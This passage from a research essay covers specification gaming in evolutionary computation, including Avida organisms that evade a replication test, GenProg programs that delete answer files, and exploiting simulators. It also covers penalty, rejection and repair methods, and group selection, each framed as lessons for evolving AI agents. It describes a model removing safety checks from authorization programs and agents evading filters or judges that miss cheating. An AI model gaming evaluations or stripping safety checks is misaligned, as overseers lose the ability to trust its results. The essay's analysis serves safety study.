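Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. The new rule apparently measured replication where it happened, so the organisms had no separate test to respond to. Because an organism can't benefit from faster replication without actually replicating faster, this would have returned the detection rate to nearly 100%. Comparing each organism with its ancestors, instead of only with its parent, would also catch improvements that built up over several generations.

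This solution is hard to copy for AI agents. Ofria wanted to limit the replication rate, which in Avida is the same as fitness, and a computer can count it exactly. A developer who wants honest agents needs to measure honesty, which is not what selection rewards and is much harder to quantify. The closest equivalent would be to judge agents on samples of their real work, but someone would still have to be able to tell good work from bad.

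### How readily conditional behaviour evolves

Neither account of Ofria's experiment gives the number of generations each step took or the number of populations it occurred in. A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how often digital organisms evolve to behave differently in different environments.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Phenotypic Plasticity*, Lalejini and Ofria exposed digital organisms to two alternating environments. One rewarded an operation called NAND and punished another called NOT, and the other did the reverse. The environment switched every 100 updates, where an update is the time an average organism takes to run 30 instructions. The organisms could use an instruction to check whether an output would be rewarded or punished. After 100,000 updates, the most common organism changed its behaviour with the environment in 31 of 50 populations, and in 17 of those it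 performed only the rewarded operation in each environment. This behaviour had not evolved in any of the 50 control populations, where both operations were always rewarded.

Conditional behaviour evolved in 36 of 50 populations with faster switching, but in only 16 with slower switching. Higher mutation rates also seemed to make it less common, with 38 populations evolving it at the lowest rate and 25 at the highest, although the statistical evidence was borderline. Some lineages at the highest rate evolved conditional behaviour and then lost it.

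These organisms had a ready-made sensor, whereas Ofria's earlier organisms could use only the input numbers, so the rates don't apply directly to his. But the experiment makes his experience look less like a fluke, and it helps explain the effect of his first patch. Lalejini and Ofria list a reliable signal that distinguishes the environments as one of the conditions for this kind of behaviour to evolve. The patch randomized the test inputs, which removed that signal, and the organisms that then did well relied on chance.

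### Patches that worked and patches that moved the problem

Other researchers in the collection also patched their evaluators after finding an exploit, with mixed results.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving edits to their code, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. In one set of experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were clearly still broken suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing. Every candidate then had the same fitness, so the one that deleted the files gained no advantage over the others, and selection stopped.

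GenProg also got a sorting program to pass its tests by making it always return an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. When the evaluator limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually solved the problem in every case by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour, and that GenProg then repaired the programs properly.

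Patches also worked for Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures made of blocks in the 1990s. His simulator calculated motion in small steps, and fast movements made its errors add up. Some creatures evolved to swim at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. When Sims selected for jumping, others knocked two of their own corners together, which set off a bug that threw them into the air. After Sims fixed the simulator, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that didn't rely on its errors.

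Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, with less success. He first scored each creature by the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures then improved their scores almost tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long pole with a heavy head on top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The change had replaced an obvious exploit, the motionless tower, with one that was harder to spot, because the somersault looked like a spectacular success from the scores alone.

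William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model allowed. They corrected the model and ran the search again, but the new results violated a different law of physics. The physicists ended the collaboration before they had finished fixing the model.

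Randomizing the test, which only partly worked for Ofria, solved a problem for Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. They were evolving neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They had accidentally presented food and poison in alternation, and some networks ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. Once the order was random, alternating did no better than guessing, while a network that learned could still do well. Ofria's organisms could obey his rule only by not improving, so even an unreliable way around the test helped them. A patch seems more likely to end the problem if it leaves a legitimate way to succeed.

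That pattern comes from a handful of stories, though, which are a poor basis for estimating how often patches work. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32. They were not collecting runs in which nothing odd happened.

The collection also can't include exploits that nobody noticed. Ofria found his because he was watching replication rates in the main population as well as in the test. Krcah looked at the creatures themselves, and the GenProg researchers read the programs. In each case the evidence came from outside the score that drove selection. If exploits occurred in experiments where nobody looked beyond the score, the researchers would have recorded them as successes.

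### What happens to an ability when its reward stops

The pressure continued in all of these cases. Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, tested what happens to abilities produced by selection once they stop being useful.

She first evolved ten generalist organisms in an environment that rewarded nine logic operations. Each could perform six to nine of them, including EQU. She then started ten new populations from each generalist and rewarded only EQU for another 100,000 updates, without penalizing the other operations.

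Most populations lost some of their unused operations, but only 7 of the 100 lost them all. A shortage of mutations can't explain why the other 93 kept some. When Ostrowski took the generalist whose descendants had kept the most operations and stopped rewarding any operation, including EQU, all ten populations lost every operation.

The operations that survived shared instructions with EQU. Ostrowski disabled each instruction in the generalists' genomes in turn and recorded which operations stopped working. In one generalist, every instruction needed for OR was also needed for EQU. A mutation that broke OR would therefore break EQU too, and all ten populations descended from that organism kept OR. Operations with no instructions of their own were the most likely to survive, and the chance of survival fell quickly as the number of such instructions rose. OR even became more frequent in populations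 that evolved to perform EQU more often, although OR itself was not rewarded.

She also looked at the mutations that destroyed the unused operations. Her figures for all ten generalists add up to 470 such mutations, of which 167 (36%) made the organism fitter, compared with 24% of the other mutations in the same lineages. So some operations disappeared because losing them was an advantage, perhaps because they wasted processor time or interfered with EQU. But most disappeared through neutral or harmful mutations that spread by chance or alongside useful ones. In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) found a similar pattern in bacteria. *E. coli* that evolved on one nutrient for many generations lost the ability to use others mainly because neutral mutations accumulated.

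By analogy, if a safety routine slowed an agent down, selection could start to remove it as soon as developers stopped checking for it. A routine that put the agent at no disadvantage could still decay, but more slowly. The safest arrangement would be to make the agent's rewarded work depend on the routine. For example, if a program can open a file only through the function that checks permissions, breaking the check also breaks the program.

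The analogy is weaker when safety means not doing something. Ostrowski's organisms lost working code, which random mutations can easily break. An agent that has stopped cheating would have to regain an exploit, which random mutations are much less likely to produce, though selection would favour the exploit once it appeared. Her experiment provides little evidence about how quickly that would happen.

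### When punishment fails even though detection is perfect

The entanglement that preserves a useful trait can also preserve an unwanted one. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) compared withholding a reward with active punishment in two of the generalists. They rewarded EQU and either ignored a second operation or took away processor time each time an organism performed it. Avida checks every output, so the second operation was detected every time. Each combination had 100 populations.

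| Unwanted operation | Populations that lost it when unrewarded | Populations that lost it when punished |
|---|---|---|
| OR, first generalist | 3 | 100 |
| OR, second generalist | 2 | 100 |
| AND, second generalist | 1 | 47 |

Punishment eliminated OR every time, even though OR was linked to EQU and almost always survived when the researchers only stopped rewarding it. But 53 populations still performed AND after 100,000 updates, or about 2,800 generations on average.

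The organisms performed AND openly, despite the penalty. The reward for EQU had a weight of 5 and the penalty for AND a weight of 2, so an organism that performed both three times still came out ahead (15 − 6 = 9). To do better, a lineage had to lose AND and keep EQU, and few mutations could do that. In the 46 populations where Ostrowski and colleagues could measure the fitness effect, 27 of the losses of AND involved two or more mutations at once, almost 12 times the share expected by chance. Deleting every organism that performed AND would not have been an easy fix, because the founding organism performed it and the population would have been wiped out at the start.

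Populations that evolved under the penalty for AND unexpectedly ended up performing EQU more often, an average of 343 times per lifetime against 261 in populations without the penalty. They were also fitter in an environment with no penalty. Of the 46 mutational steps that removed AND, 32 would have been harmful in that environment, so selection without the penalty would usually have blocked these steps toward better programs. A safety pressure therefore doesn't always reduce performance. But this benefit appeared in only one of the three pairings, and the researchers measured the transplanted organisms' fitness at a single moment, which doesn't show whether AND would have evolved again.

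### Random mutations and edits by a language model

Avida's mutations are random changes to single instructions, so complex code rarely appears in one step. The shortest program Ofria could write for EQU takes 19 lines in Avida's language. In an experiment described in Discover, the Avida team ran 50 populations for 16,000 generations and rewarded simpler operations as well as EQU. EQU evolved in 23 of the populations. When the team removed the rewards for the simpler operations, EQU never evolved.

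A language model can write the same comparison in one line of ordinary code, without being rewarded for intermediate steps. It can write exploits the same way, so the thousands of generations in Avida experiments are a bad guide to how long evolving AI agents will take to exploit an evaluator. The step that took Ofria's organisms a while could happen in the first round. It might also never happen if the model has learned not to cheat, whereas random mutation has no tendency either way.

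Entanglement should also matter less. A model asked to remove AND and keep EQU could rewrite both operations together, which makes unwanted behaviour easier to remove than in Avida. But the model could also remove a safety check and keep the useful code around it. GPT-5.6 Sol did something close to this to the authorization programs.

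## Penalty, rejection and repair in constrained evolutionary optimization

Constrained optimization is the search for the best candidate that obeys a set of rules, such as the lightest beam that can carry a certain load. Evolutionary algorithms have no built-in way to handle such rules, so researchers have spent decades comparing methods of handling them. Ostrowski and colleagues used a penalty when they took processor time away from organisms that performed AND. Other methods reject candidates that break the rules, rank them separately, or repair them.

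Researchers in constrained evolutionary optimization have often compared several methods on the same problems, which hardly anyone has done for AI agents. They have found that a search often reaches a better solution that follows the rules if it keeps some candidates that break them. But their experiments measure every violation exactly, while safety checks miss some.

### A knapsack with three items

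Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello (2011), in *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization*, write the general problem as finding the candidate x that minimizes f(x) subject to:

gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0

Each g expresses a limit, and each h expresses a value that a candidate must match exactly. If a design may cost at most 100, then g(x) is its cost minus 100, and a positive g(x) is the amount overspent. A candidate that satisfies every rule is legal (researchers usually say "feasible").

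A standard test is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that a knapsack can hold. Suppose the capacity is 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 10, B weighs 5 and is worth 8, and C weighs 4 and is worth 6. The best set within the limit is A and C, which weighs 10 and is worth 16. A and B are worth 18 but weigh 11, and all three items are worth 24 but weigh 15.

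An evolutionary algorithm can store each load as a string of bits, one per item, so 101 means AC. Mutation flips bits at random. Without a rule about weight, selection would soon fill the population with ABC.

### Penalties

Penalties in this field usually depend on how far a candidate breaks the rules. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello give the general form for a problem in which low scores are better:

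score = f(x) + Σ rᵢ × max(0, gᵢ(x))² + Σ cⱼ × |hⱼ(x)|

The constants r and c set the severity of the penalty. In the knapsack, where high scores are better, the simplest penalized score is value minus r times the excess weight. AB then scores 18 − r and beats AC if r is below 2. ABC scores 24 − 5r and beats both of the others if r is below 1.5.

*Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) describes a "minimum penalty rule", which keeps the penalty just above the level at which an illegal candidate would win. In the knapsack example, this puts r slightly above 2. If the penalty is much lower, the search wastes time on illegal candidates. If it is much higher, the search may move away from the boundary between legal and illegal candidates, where the best solution often lies. The rule is hard to follow in practice. Finding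 the right penalty for the knapsack required knowing the value of the best legal load, which the search is supposed to find.

The shape of the penalty matters too. *A Comparison of GAs Penalizing Infeasible Solutions and Repairing Infeasible Solutions*, by He, Zhou and Yao, analyses three penalties: ln(1 + ρ × excess), ρ × excess, and ρ² × excess², where ρ is the highest value per unit of weight of any item. In the example, ρ is 10/6, or about 1.67, and each penalty makes a different load win.

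| Load | Excess weight | Value | Score, logarithmic penalty | Score, linear penalty | Score, quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | **16** |
| AB | 1 | 18 | 17.0 | **16.3** | 15.2 |
| ABC | 5 | 24 | **21.8** | 15.7 | −45.4 |

All three are static penalties, which keep the same formula throughout the search. Some set a separate severity for each rule and each level of violation. Michalewicz reports in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* that one such method needs 45 settings for five rules with four levels each.

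A dynamic penalty grows over time, so the search explores freely at first and becomes strict later. Joines and Houck multiply the violation by (C × t)^α, where t is the generation number. With C = 0.5 and α = 2, the multiplier is 25 in generation 10 and 2,500 in generation 100. Michalewicz found that with these values the search sometimes settled early on an illegal solution, or on a legal one far from the best.

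Adaptive penalties respond to the state of the population. One early version changes the penalty's severity according to whether the best candidates of recent generations satisfied the constraints. This avoids a fixed schedule. But if the method were used as a safety pressure and cheating became covert, measured violations would fall, and the penalty might fall too.

### Rejection, and why it can block the search

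Rejection, which this literature calls the "death penalty", has no parameters to set. Michalewicz judged that it works reasonably well if legal candidates make up a good part of the search space and form a convex region. In his tests on five numerical problems where at most 0.5% of the search space was legal, rejection did worse than the other methods he surveyed, even though it had the advantage of starting from a legal population.

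Rejecting every illegal candidate can hinder a search, because illegal candidates can contain useful parts and the route from a good legal candidate to a better one may pass through illegal ones. In an example from He and colleagues, a load can weigh at most 99, and there are 100 items to choose from. One item weighs 99 and is worth 1,000, while each of the others weighs 1 and is worth 1. A search can easily arrive at the load containing all 99 light items, which is legal and worth 99. The best load is the heavy item alone, but adding it before removing every light item exceeds the capacity.

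Adding the heavy item to the light ones makes the load illegal, and removing a light item lowers the value. A search that rejects illegal loads and keeps only improvements would therefore have to remove all 99 light items and add the heavy one in a single mutation, which random bit flips will practically never do.

Rejection also gives no direction if the whole population is illegal, as it was at the start of the Avida experiment that punished AND.

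### Ranking rules

A less drastic approach keeps illegal candidates but controls how they rank. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello describe a popular version by Kalyanmoy Deb, which compares two candidates at a time. If both are legal, the one with the better objective wins. If only one is legal, it wins. If neither is legal, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

These feasibility rules need no penalty settings, and they still guide a population with no legal candidates. In the knapsack, they rank AC above AB, and AB above ABC. But the search can settle too early, because any legal candidate, however poor, beats every illegal one.

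The ε-constrained method treats any violation up to a tolerance, ε, as legal. With ε = 1, AB counts as legal and beats AC. The designer usually reduces ε as the search goes on.

*Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) describes an algorithm that ranks candidates partly by chance. It starts with the candidates in random order and goes down the list, comparing each with the next. If both are legal, it puts the one with the better objective first. If at least one is illegal, it compares their objectives with probability P_f, and otherwise compares their violations. It repeats this until the order stops changing or it reaches a set number of passes, and the highest-ranked candidates become parents.

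With P_f = 0.45, AB would beat AC in 45% of direct comparisons. A value just under one half slightly favours legal candidates but still gives many illegal ones a real chance of reproducing.

Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 standard problems, with 30 runs of each. It found the best known solution to six of them in every run. They then set P_f to zero, so that legal candidates always ranked above illegal ones. Results got worse on six problems and stayed about the same on the others. In one of the problems where results got worse, the legal region consists of many small, separate spheres, and a search has to cross illegal territory to move between them. They describe illegal candidates as potential "bridges" between legal regions.

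Too much tolerance was also harmful. With P_f raised only slightly, to 0.475, the search found a legal solution to one problem in just 6 of 30 runs, although its results improved on most of the other problems. Stochastic ranking also beat Joines and Houck's dynamic penalty, run with the same evolutionary algorithm, on best, median, mean and worst results for ten of the 13 problems, so its success didn't come only from the underlying algorithm.

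Designers can also treat the objective and the violations as separate goals. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. In the knapsack, AC dominates BC because neither is overweight and BC is worth less, at 14. But AC, AB and ABC don't dominate one another, since each gain in value comes with more excess weight. A search that keeps all undominated candidates would keep all three. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello note that the basic method has no preference for legal candidates. A search like this over AI agents would preserve a range of trade-offs between performance and safety, including very unsafe ones, and someone would still have to decide which agents could run.

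### Repair compared with penalties

For a knapsack, greedy repair removes the items with the least value per unit of weight until the load fits. In the example, A is worth 1.67 per unit, B 1.6 and C 1.5. Starting from ABC, the procedure drops C, then drops B because AB is still too heavy. That leaves only A, worth 10. If the procedure then refills the spare space, B doesn't fit but C does, which gives AC, the best legal load.

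Michalewicz ran an influential comparison in the 1990s, which He and colleagues describe and partly repeat. It tested logarithmic, linear and quadratic penalties, greedy repair, and random repair, which removes items at random. The knapsack problems had 100, 250 or 500 items and one of two capacities, either very small or half the total weight of the items. Neither repair method refilled the knapsack after removing items.

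When the capacity was small, Michalewicz's penalty methods found no load within the limit in 500 generations, and greedy repair did best. When the capacity was larger, the logarithmic penalty did best. These results led to the view that repair suits tight limits and penalties suit loose ones.

*A comparison of GAs using penalizing infeasible solutions and repairing infeasible solutions* (He and Zhou, 2007) is a one-page paper on the small-capacity case. The longer analysis with Yao covers both capacities and reports a new experiment with 90 problems, half at each capacity. Each method's result on a problem is the average of ten runs. Greedy repair produced the best load on all 90 problems without crossover (the mixing of two parents) and on 84 with it. The linear and quadratic penalties each did best on three of the remaining six, and the logarithmic penalty on none.

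The table gives average values for 500 items whose weights and values were unrelated, without crossover.

| Method | Small capacity | Half the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic penalty | no legal load | 1,491 |
| Linear penalty | 131 | 3,602 |
| Quadratic penalty | 157 | 3,533 |
| Random repair | 223 | 3,704 |
| Greedy repair | 491 | 5,082 |

Greedy repair found solutions worth about three times as much as those found with the best penalty at the small capacity, and 41% more at the larger one. Random repair beat the best penalty by only 3% at the larger capacity, so most of greedy repair's advantage there came from how it chose which items to remove. This is similar to the conclusion of He and colleagues that methods which use knowledge of the problem do better than general ones.

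Their theory helps explain why repair is fast. Suppose there are 100 items, each mutation flips each bit with 1% probability, and a full knapsack would improve if one particular item replaced the worst one. With greedy repair, a mutation only has to add the better item, which happens about once in 100 attempts, and the repair immediately removes the worst one. With a penalty, the overloaded knapsack has to survive selection until a second mutation removes the worst item, which also happens about once in 100 attempts.

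He and colleagues also prove that a penalty can fail completely. If an illegal candidate scores higher than the best legal one, a search that keeps only its best candidate may never reach the best legal one, but a search that lets some lower-scoring candidates survive will reach it eventually.

### Why the logarithmic penalty seemed to win

He and colleagues' results contradict Michalewicz's finding about the logarithmic penalty, and their analysis suggests why. A logarithm grows so slowly that the penalty for packing every item is usually small. They show that if the best legal load leaves out at least 3 ln n of the n items, packing all of them scores higher than any legal load. For 100 items, that means leaving out at least 14, which is likely if the knapsack can hold only half the total weight.

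Results in *An Evolutionary Approach to the Zero/One Knapsack Problem* suggest that some researchers may have counted overloaded knapsacks as solutions. This later study by Simões and Costa reused Michalewicz's set-up to compare ways of combining parent solutions. One version had 100 items with weights from 1 to 10, each worth its weight plus 5, and a knapsack that could hold half their total weight. All the items together should be worth about 1,050, and the best legal load about 620. The logarithmic penalty for packing every item is only about 7. The results reported for this penalty range from 1,012 to 1,055, close to the score of a fully packed, illegal knapsack.

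The same problem in Michalewicz's comparison could plausibly explain why the logarithmic penalty came first in one experiment and last in another. It would also mean that a weak penalty looked successful because the researchers judged it by the score it had failed to correct, much as Krcah's falling creatures looked like excellent jumpers until he watched them. The evidence doesn't prove that Michalewicz's comparison had this problem, and Simões and Costa's tables may contain other errors, since some of the values they report for repair are also too high for any legal load.

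### Rules that change during the search

Most of these comparisons keep the constraints fixed. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues, 2018) compared a fixed penalty, feasibility rules, the ε-constrained method and stochastic ranking, with 30 runs of each. Its 14 test problems included some in which the constraints changed during the search. The study left out repair because repair uses extra evaluations, which would have given it an unfair advantage.

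No method was best overall. Feasibility rules and the ε-constrained method had the lowest average errors. On one problem, the average error was 0.22 with feasibility rules and 2.32 with the penalty. But the penalty most reliably got very close to the best solution, and stochastic ranking was the fastest when it succeeded.

The results give only weak support to the idea that methods that tolerate illegal candidates cope better with new rules. Those candidates may become legal when the rules change, but feasibility rules, a strict method, still had some of the lowest errors. For AI agents, the better precaution is probably to rescore the archive when a rule changes, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did with their authorization programs.

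### Writing the repair back or using it only for scoring

After repairing a candidate, an algorithm can either replace the original with the corrected version, so that children inherit the correction, or use the corrected version only to calculate a score and keep the original. Researchers call the first approach Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on changes acquired during life, and the second Baldwinian, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin.

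If the population contains ABC, both approaches repair it to AC and give it AC's score of 16. Write-back then stores AC, while scoring-only repair keeps ABC, which is still five units too heavy.

Researchers disagreed about whether to write repaired solutions back into the population until Orvosh and Davis tried writing back only some of them. On three combinatorial problems (ones that involve choosing or arranging items), writing back 5% of repairs worked better than writing back all or none. Other researchers have had good results with rates of 20% or 40% on other kinds of problem, so 5% isn't best for every problem.

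*Comparison between Lamarckian and Baldwinian Repair on Multiobjective 0/1 Knapsack Problems* (Ishibuchi, Kaige and Narukawa, 2005) compared write-back (Lamarckian) repair with scoring-only (Baldwinian) repair. The task was to choose from 500 items to maximize the value of two knapsacks at once. Each run had a population of 200 and lasted 500 generations. The paper measured how far the solutions were from the best possible trade-offs between the two knapsacks, averaged over 30 runs, so lower figures are better. With one order for removing items, the average distance was 324 with write-back repair and 239 with scoring-only repair. With a more varied order, the distances were 155 and 100. Both kinds of repair also did better than a penalty.

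Scoring-only repair therefore found better solutions, but when Ishibuchi and colleagues examined the stored candidates in a single run, none of the 200 was legal after the third generation. Each candidate contained about 60 items too many, whereas with write-back the repair had to remove only a few items from each new candidate. With the more varied removal order, the excess under scoring-only repair kept growing for all 500 generations.

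This probably happens because selection acts only on the repaired version. ABC and AC receive the same score, so selection doesn't favour the one that needs no repair. The spare items may also give later mutations more material to change. Ishibuchi and colleagues think these items helped keep the population diverse in the runs with the varied order.

Something similar could happen to AI agents. Suppose a filter blocks forbidden commands, and each agent is scored on what it achieves with the filter running. If blocked attempts don't lower the score, an agent that often attempts forbidden commands would score as well as one that never does. The attempts could become more common over many generations, even though every recorded action looked safe. If the agents later ran without the filter, the unsafe behaviour would appear at once. None of these studies tested AI agents, so this is an inference,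 but it follows from how the score is calculated.

Write-back avoids this problem by changing what the agent's descendants inherit. Harmony Harness does something similar when it replaces test-specific mechanisms with general ones in the harness itself. But a write-back rate that works well for knapsack problems could be bad for safety, since a rate of 5% means that 95% of repaired candidates are still stored in their uncorrected form.

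A developer could also keep scoring-only repair but penalize its use. Coello Coello lists the effort of repairing a candidate as a possible basis for a penalty. If each item removed from the knapsack lowered the score by even 0.1 points, ABC would score less than AC, and selection would start to favour loads that needed no repair. For an agent, the equivalent would be a small deduction for every command that the filter blocks. This might also select for agents that evade the filter instead of avoiding the forbidden commands, so the filter would need a high detection rate.

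### When the scale is wrong

Now suppose the scale shows B's weight as 4 instead of 5. AB then appears to weigh 10 and wins with a score of 18. The penalty subtracts nothing, whether r is 3 or 3,000. Rejection lets AB through, and the ranking rules treat it as a legal load that is better than AC.

Repair also leaves AB unchanged, and it may even create it. With the faulty scale, B appears to be worth 2 per unit of weight, more than A or C. Repair therefore reduces ABC to AB by dropping C first, then stops because the remaining load appears to fit. The same procedure produced the best legal load when the scale was accurate, but now it produces an illegal one, which write-back would put directly into the population.

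The scale makes the same error every time, so weighing AB again wouldn't help. An error that varied between weighings would be easier to deal with, because some weighings would catch AB. AB is worth 12.5% more than AC, so the threshold formula implies that rejection would stop it from spreading if the scale caught it more than about 11% of the time. This assumes that the number of descendants is proportional to value and that the algorithm weighs every child.

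In the optimization benchmarks, by contrast, the computer is given every weight or evaluates every equation. Their rankings of methods therefore apply most directly to safety rules that software can check completely, such as a limit on memory use or a ban on writing to a certain folder. When a judge model has to recognize cheating, a better constraint-handling method can improve the search among honest agents and detected cheats, but it does nothing about cheats that the judge consistently misses.

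Cheating is also harder to measure by degree. Coello Coello cites guidelines by Richardson and colleagues, who found that penalties based on how far a solution is from being legal work better than penalties that only count broken rules. A knapsack one unit too heavy is closer to legal than one five units too heavy. But a judge that decides whether an agent copied the answers usually gives a yes or a no, and a program with a shorter list of copied answers isn't necessarily closer to solving the task.

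Repair also requires a known way to reach a correct form. Removing items from a knapsack always works eventually, because an empty knapsack is legal. Some safety failures also have a known fix. A developer can restore a missing permission check by bringing back the original program, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did. But deleting the lookup table from a program that memorized its tests doesn't make it solve the problem, because someone still has to write the missing solution. Even in optimization, repair was long used mostly for packing, routing and similar problems. When Michalewicz wrote his survey, he knew of no evolutionary method that repaired candidates in numerical problems.

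Keeping rule-breaking candidates as bridges is also riskier with agents. An overloaded knapsack in an optimization problem harms nobody, and the researcher can ignore it when choosing the final answer. An agent that breaks a rule may do damage during its evaluation, and its descendants may inherit the exploit in a form the checks miss. A developer who keeps such candidates would at least need to run them in isolation and check any descendants more strictly than usual.

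Keeping infeasible solutions as bridges may also help AI agents less, because bridges matter most when mutations are small. In the knapsack example, random bit flips could almost never replace 99 light items with the heavy one, but a language model that understood the problem could do it in a single edit. If this holds for agents in general, rejecting detected cheats would hinder an AI search less than it hindered Michalewicz's algorithms, though none of these experiments used a language model to make the changes.

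## Selecting whole groups: animals, robots and teams of AI agents

Penalties, rejection and repair all apply to one candidate at a time. This works for knapsacks because they don't affect one another. Hens that share a cage do, as do AI agents that share a codebase or a budget, and an individual in a group can often score well by taking from the rest. A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs may be breeding from bullies whose cage mates lay fewer eggs or die.

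Group selection keeps or discards whole groups, which gives their members a "shared fate", according to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*. Behaviour that helps the group can therefore spread even if no one understands why it helps. The method has worked well on hens, beetles and simulated robots. There is much less evidence about AI agents, because the recent studies of safety and cooperation in AI teams did not select teams over generations.

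### Selection between groups and within them

A cooperator helps its group at some cost to itself, and a free rider takes the benefit without paying. (Biologists also call free riders cheats, but they exploit their group and not a test.) Free riders do better than the cooperators around them, while groups with many cooperators do better than groups with few. *The Price equation program* separates these two effects by applying the Price equation to groups instead of individuals:

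Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p is the share of cooperators in a group, Δp̄ is the change in their share of the whole population, and w is the group's relative fitness. The covariance now measures selection between groups, and the other term, which earlier described transmission, averages the changes within groups.

Suppose one group of ten has eight cooperators and another has two, with free riders making up the rest of each group. A cooperator leaves 1 + 2p offspring, where p is the fraction of cooperators in its group, and a free rider in the same group leaves 0.5 more. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

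| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Offspring per free rider | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Total offspring | 27 | 18 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 20.8 (77%) | 2.8 (16%) |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises from 50% to 52% (23.6 of 45) in the whole population, because group A grows faster. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the equation, the relative fitness is 1.2 for group A and 0.8 for group B. Selection between the groups adds 6.0 percentage points to the cooperators' share and selection within them removes 3.6, for a net gain of 2.4 points.

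The gain doesn't last if the groups stay as they are. If both keep growing by the same rule, cooperators peak at about 57% of the population after four generations, fall below half after seven, and are down to about 2% after 20. Group A soon makes up nearly the whole population, so selection between groups has almost no effect, while free riders keep gaining inside group A.

Groups therefore have to compete repeatedly and differ each time. If everyone were reassigned at random to new groups of ten, the groups would differ only slightly in their share of cooperators, so the overall share would fall from 52% to about 49% on average in the next generation. If each new group instead descended from a single parent, every group would consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of free riders. The free riders would have nobody to exploit, and the cooperators' overall share would rise to about 69%.

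Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, reaches a similar conclusion in general terms. He shows that groups will look designed for their own success only if there is almost no selection within them. This can happen when all members are genetically identical (clonality) or when competition between members is repressed.

### Hens, beetles and quail

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment, begun in 1982, on White Leghorn hens. Hens in crowded cages peck and sometimes kill one another, which is why farmers trim their beaks. Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group.

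Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and survival rose from 169 to 348 days a year. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. The hens laid faster, at 68 eggs per 100 days instead of 52, but most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

An unselected control line, with each hen caged alone, had a mortality of 9.1% in the sixth generation. The selected hens therefore died no more often in shared cages than unselected hens did alone. This control can't show how unselected hens would have done in shared cages by then, so some of the improvement could in principle have come from better conditions.

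A direct comparison makes that explanation less likely. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) recounts that when breeders started from the same hens but selected individuals for their own egg production, survival got worse. The hens pecked out one another's feathers, deaths from cannibalism rose, and annual egg production fell.

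The biologist Michael Wade had earlier selected whole groups of flour beetles for large or small populations. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small ones averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Wade formed his groups at random, and *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* notes that group selection worked in both directions, while selecting individuals did not. Group selection can therefore work even with random groups. But Wade chose which groups could reproduce at all, which is much stronger selection than the 27 to 18 advantage in the worked example.

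Relatedness can still make a large difference. Muir and colleagues selected quail for weight at 43 days, counting birds that died early as weighing nothing. One line lived in cages of 16 half-siblings, while in the other line no two birds in a cage had the same father. The researchers used the same statistical method to choose parents in both lines. Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 g per round in the family cages and 0.13 g in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

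Housing mattered because an aggressive bird in a family cage injures its own relatives, which lowers its family's estimated breeding value, while in a mixed cage the injuries count against other families. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an earlier quail experiment in which selecting only for a bird's direct effect on its own weight increased deaths and did not increase weight. A method that also counted each bird's effect on its cage mates did increase weight.

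However, group selection discards whole families, which leaves fewer to breed from. This increases inbreeding and can use up the variation that later selection depends on. Muir and colleagues calculate that breeders could get nearly the best response in quail by giving the group's performance only 20% of the weight in selection. An open-ended system that depends on a varied archive might also do better with a mixture of individual and group scores than with group scores alone.

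### Robots that signalled honestly or deceptively

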